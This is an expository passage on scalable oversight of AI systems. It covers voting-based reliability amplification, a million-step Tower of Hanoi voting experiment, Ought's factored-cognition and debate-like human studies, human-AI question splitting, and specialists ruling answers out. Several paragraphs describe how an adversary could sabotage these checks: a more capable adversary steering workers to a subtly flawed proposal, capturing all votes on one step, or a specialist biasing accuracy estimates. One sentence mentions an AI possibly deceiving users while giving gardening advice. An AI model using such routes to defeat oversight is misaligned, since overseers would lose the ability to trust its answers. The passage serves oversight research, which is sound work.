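Christiano proposes reliability amplification as a remedy for accumulating errors. Three workers discuss one part of the question, each proposes an answer, and each then approves any proposals they consider acceptable. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Approval voting is useful because an open-ended question can have many good answers, so three honest workers may each propose a different one.

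Engineers have long used a simpler form of this idea in computers. Lyons analyzed a circuit that takes the majority output of three identical modules. Condorcet's formula applies if the modules fail independently and the voting circuit never fails. When failures are rare, the circuit reduces an error rate of ε to about 3ε².

Splitting a question adds errors, so amplification works only if voting reduces errors enough to offset them. Suppose every question splits into ten parts, each part splits into ten more, and so on. At every level, three separate teams answer each part and vote.

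| Each worker is wrong | Final answer wrong, one level of splitting (30 answers) | Two levels (900 answers) | Three levels (27,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |
| 14.5% (5% errors plus one adversary in ten) | 44% | over 99% | over 99% |

Workers who are wrong less than about 3.5% of the time become more reliable with each level, and those who are wrong more often become less reliable. Larger votes raise this limit but need more workers.

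All these figures depend on the workers failing independently. Three copies of one model may fail on the same question for the same reason, and then voting doesn't correct the error. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains that one version's failure makes another's more likely, but calls it unfair to dismiss the approach for that reason, since industry has had good experience with it.

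Reliability amplification also assumes that honest workers can recognize good proposals, and that no adversary is much more capable than they are. A far more capable adversary could find a flaw that honest workers can't see in one of their own proposals, and steer them toward that proposal.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested step-by-step voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system repeatedly gave GPT-4.1 mini the current position and the strategy, and asked for the next move. It stopped when one move led every other by k votes. If each response is right with probability p and all the wrong responses agree, the vote picks the right move with probability

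pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong. Using a single response per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

Errors were not completely independent even in this simple puzzle. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be by chance. The system discarded very long or badly formatted responses, which removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

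The result shows that voting can control random errors over a very long task. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy, and no voter was trying to sabotage the solution. By the formula, if a tenth of the votes on every move were deliberately wrong, requiring a lead of eight votes would still give a 97% chance of success, with about ten votes per move. But an attacker who controlled all the votes on a single move could sabotage the whole solution.

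### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied whether people could split questions, a task Christiano and colleagues had left to a program. Ought (2018) called the approach factored cognition, which divides difficult thinking into small pieces for people who don't know the whole problem.

Participants first tried to complete tasks this way, but any interesting task needed an enormous number of pieces. Ought therefore switched to having them evaluate finished answers. In the experiments in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to decide which of two experts correctly answered a question about a music review. Both experts had read the review, while the judge could read at most 650 characters. One expert was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and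 for each question a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest expert. Skilled participants still made careless mistakes that could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began considering having several people do each piece of work and vote on the answer. Cases also grew quickly. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without producing a verdict. So that cases would finish, Ought had the two experts agree to explore only one path of questions, which made the procedure much more like debate.

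Ought (2020) then tried something simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and several judges rated each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

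With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Rejecting many true claims may be tolerable if the aim is to keep false ones out. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and judges disagreed widely about the same steps. With another plausible setting, only about three in five accepted claims were true.

One setting let nine false claims through, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The evidence for it was quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation showed this. A judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of noticing, and the other expert could reply only with more quotations.

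Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant, and argued for supervising how AI systems reach their answers instead of only judging the outcomes. Other researchers have kept testing divided work with people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts on average and answer each part. People answered the parts on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the answers into a final one.

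On questions where the model was least sure, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It fell by 42 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each result comes from a few dozen questions at most, so the exact sizes mean little.

Accuracy did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. When an AI system might have been behaving suspiciously while giving gardening advice, GPT-5-mini wrote subquestions about gardening and none about whether the system was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to keep the original purpose in view when it splits a question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem, along with finding out which tasks can usefully be split.

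### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions don't split into smaller ones, but specialists can still judge them from the perspective of their own fields. Yin and colleagues propose partitioned supervision, in which a randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in their field is right, and each "no" excludes that option. They estimate an AI system's accuracy from how often it avoids the excluded options. Each time the system picks an excluded option, the formula counts K − 1 errors, where K is the number of options, to make up for errors that the exclusions missed, and this makes the estimates noisy.

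Yin and colleagues also combine the estimate from exclusions with one from any available correct answers, giving more weight to the less noisy of the two. They tested GPT-5-nano on three sets of exam questions and averaged three runs. The table shows each estimate followed by the typical standard deviation of a single run.

| Test | Options | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from 300 correct answers | Estimate from 300 exclusions | Combined estimate |
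|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (science; samples of 120) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The combined estimate used K − 1 exclusions for every correct answer. It varied least from run to run but was still more than five points too high on GPQA. Exclusions work poorly when there are many options and the AI system is usually wrong. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions alone gave an accuracy of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

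Exclusions can also help improve how AI models are organized. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate workflows in two automated searches. The searches found workflows that did better than the hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. One of the new workflows listed the medical principles in a text before naming the disease category.

No specialists took part in any of these tests. The researchers generated the exclusions from known answers, so every exclusion was correct, and they left mistaken ones to future work. If a share e of the exclusions wrongly rule out the correct option, regardless of whether the AI system got the question right, the estimate of its true accuracy A changes on average by

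−e(KA − 1).

If 5% of exclusions are false, a system that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of only 61%. With ten options, the estimate drops to 40%. Collecting more exclusions doesn't help if the same share of them is false.

One false exclusion has little effect on an average over hundreds of questions. It matters much more if doctors try to settle a single diagnosis by elimination, because excluding the true disease leaves only wrong answers.

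A dishonest specialist can push the estimate either way. If one of four specialists rejects every case, the estimate for the 70% system falls to 56%. If that specialist can see the AI system's answers and falsely says "yes" whenever the system wrongly picks their option, those errors disappear from the exclusions and the estimate rises to 77%. Hiding the system's answers prevents this. To catch false rejections, the hospital could have another specialist in the same field recheck a random sample of them. This works unless both specialists are dishonest or share the same mistake.
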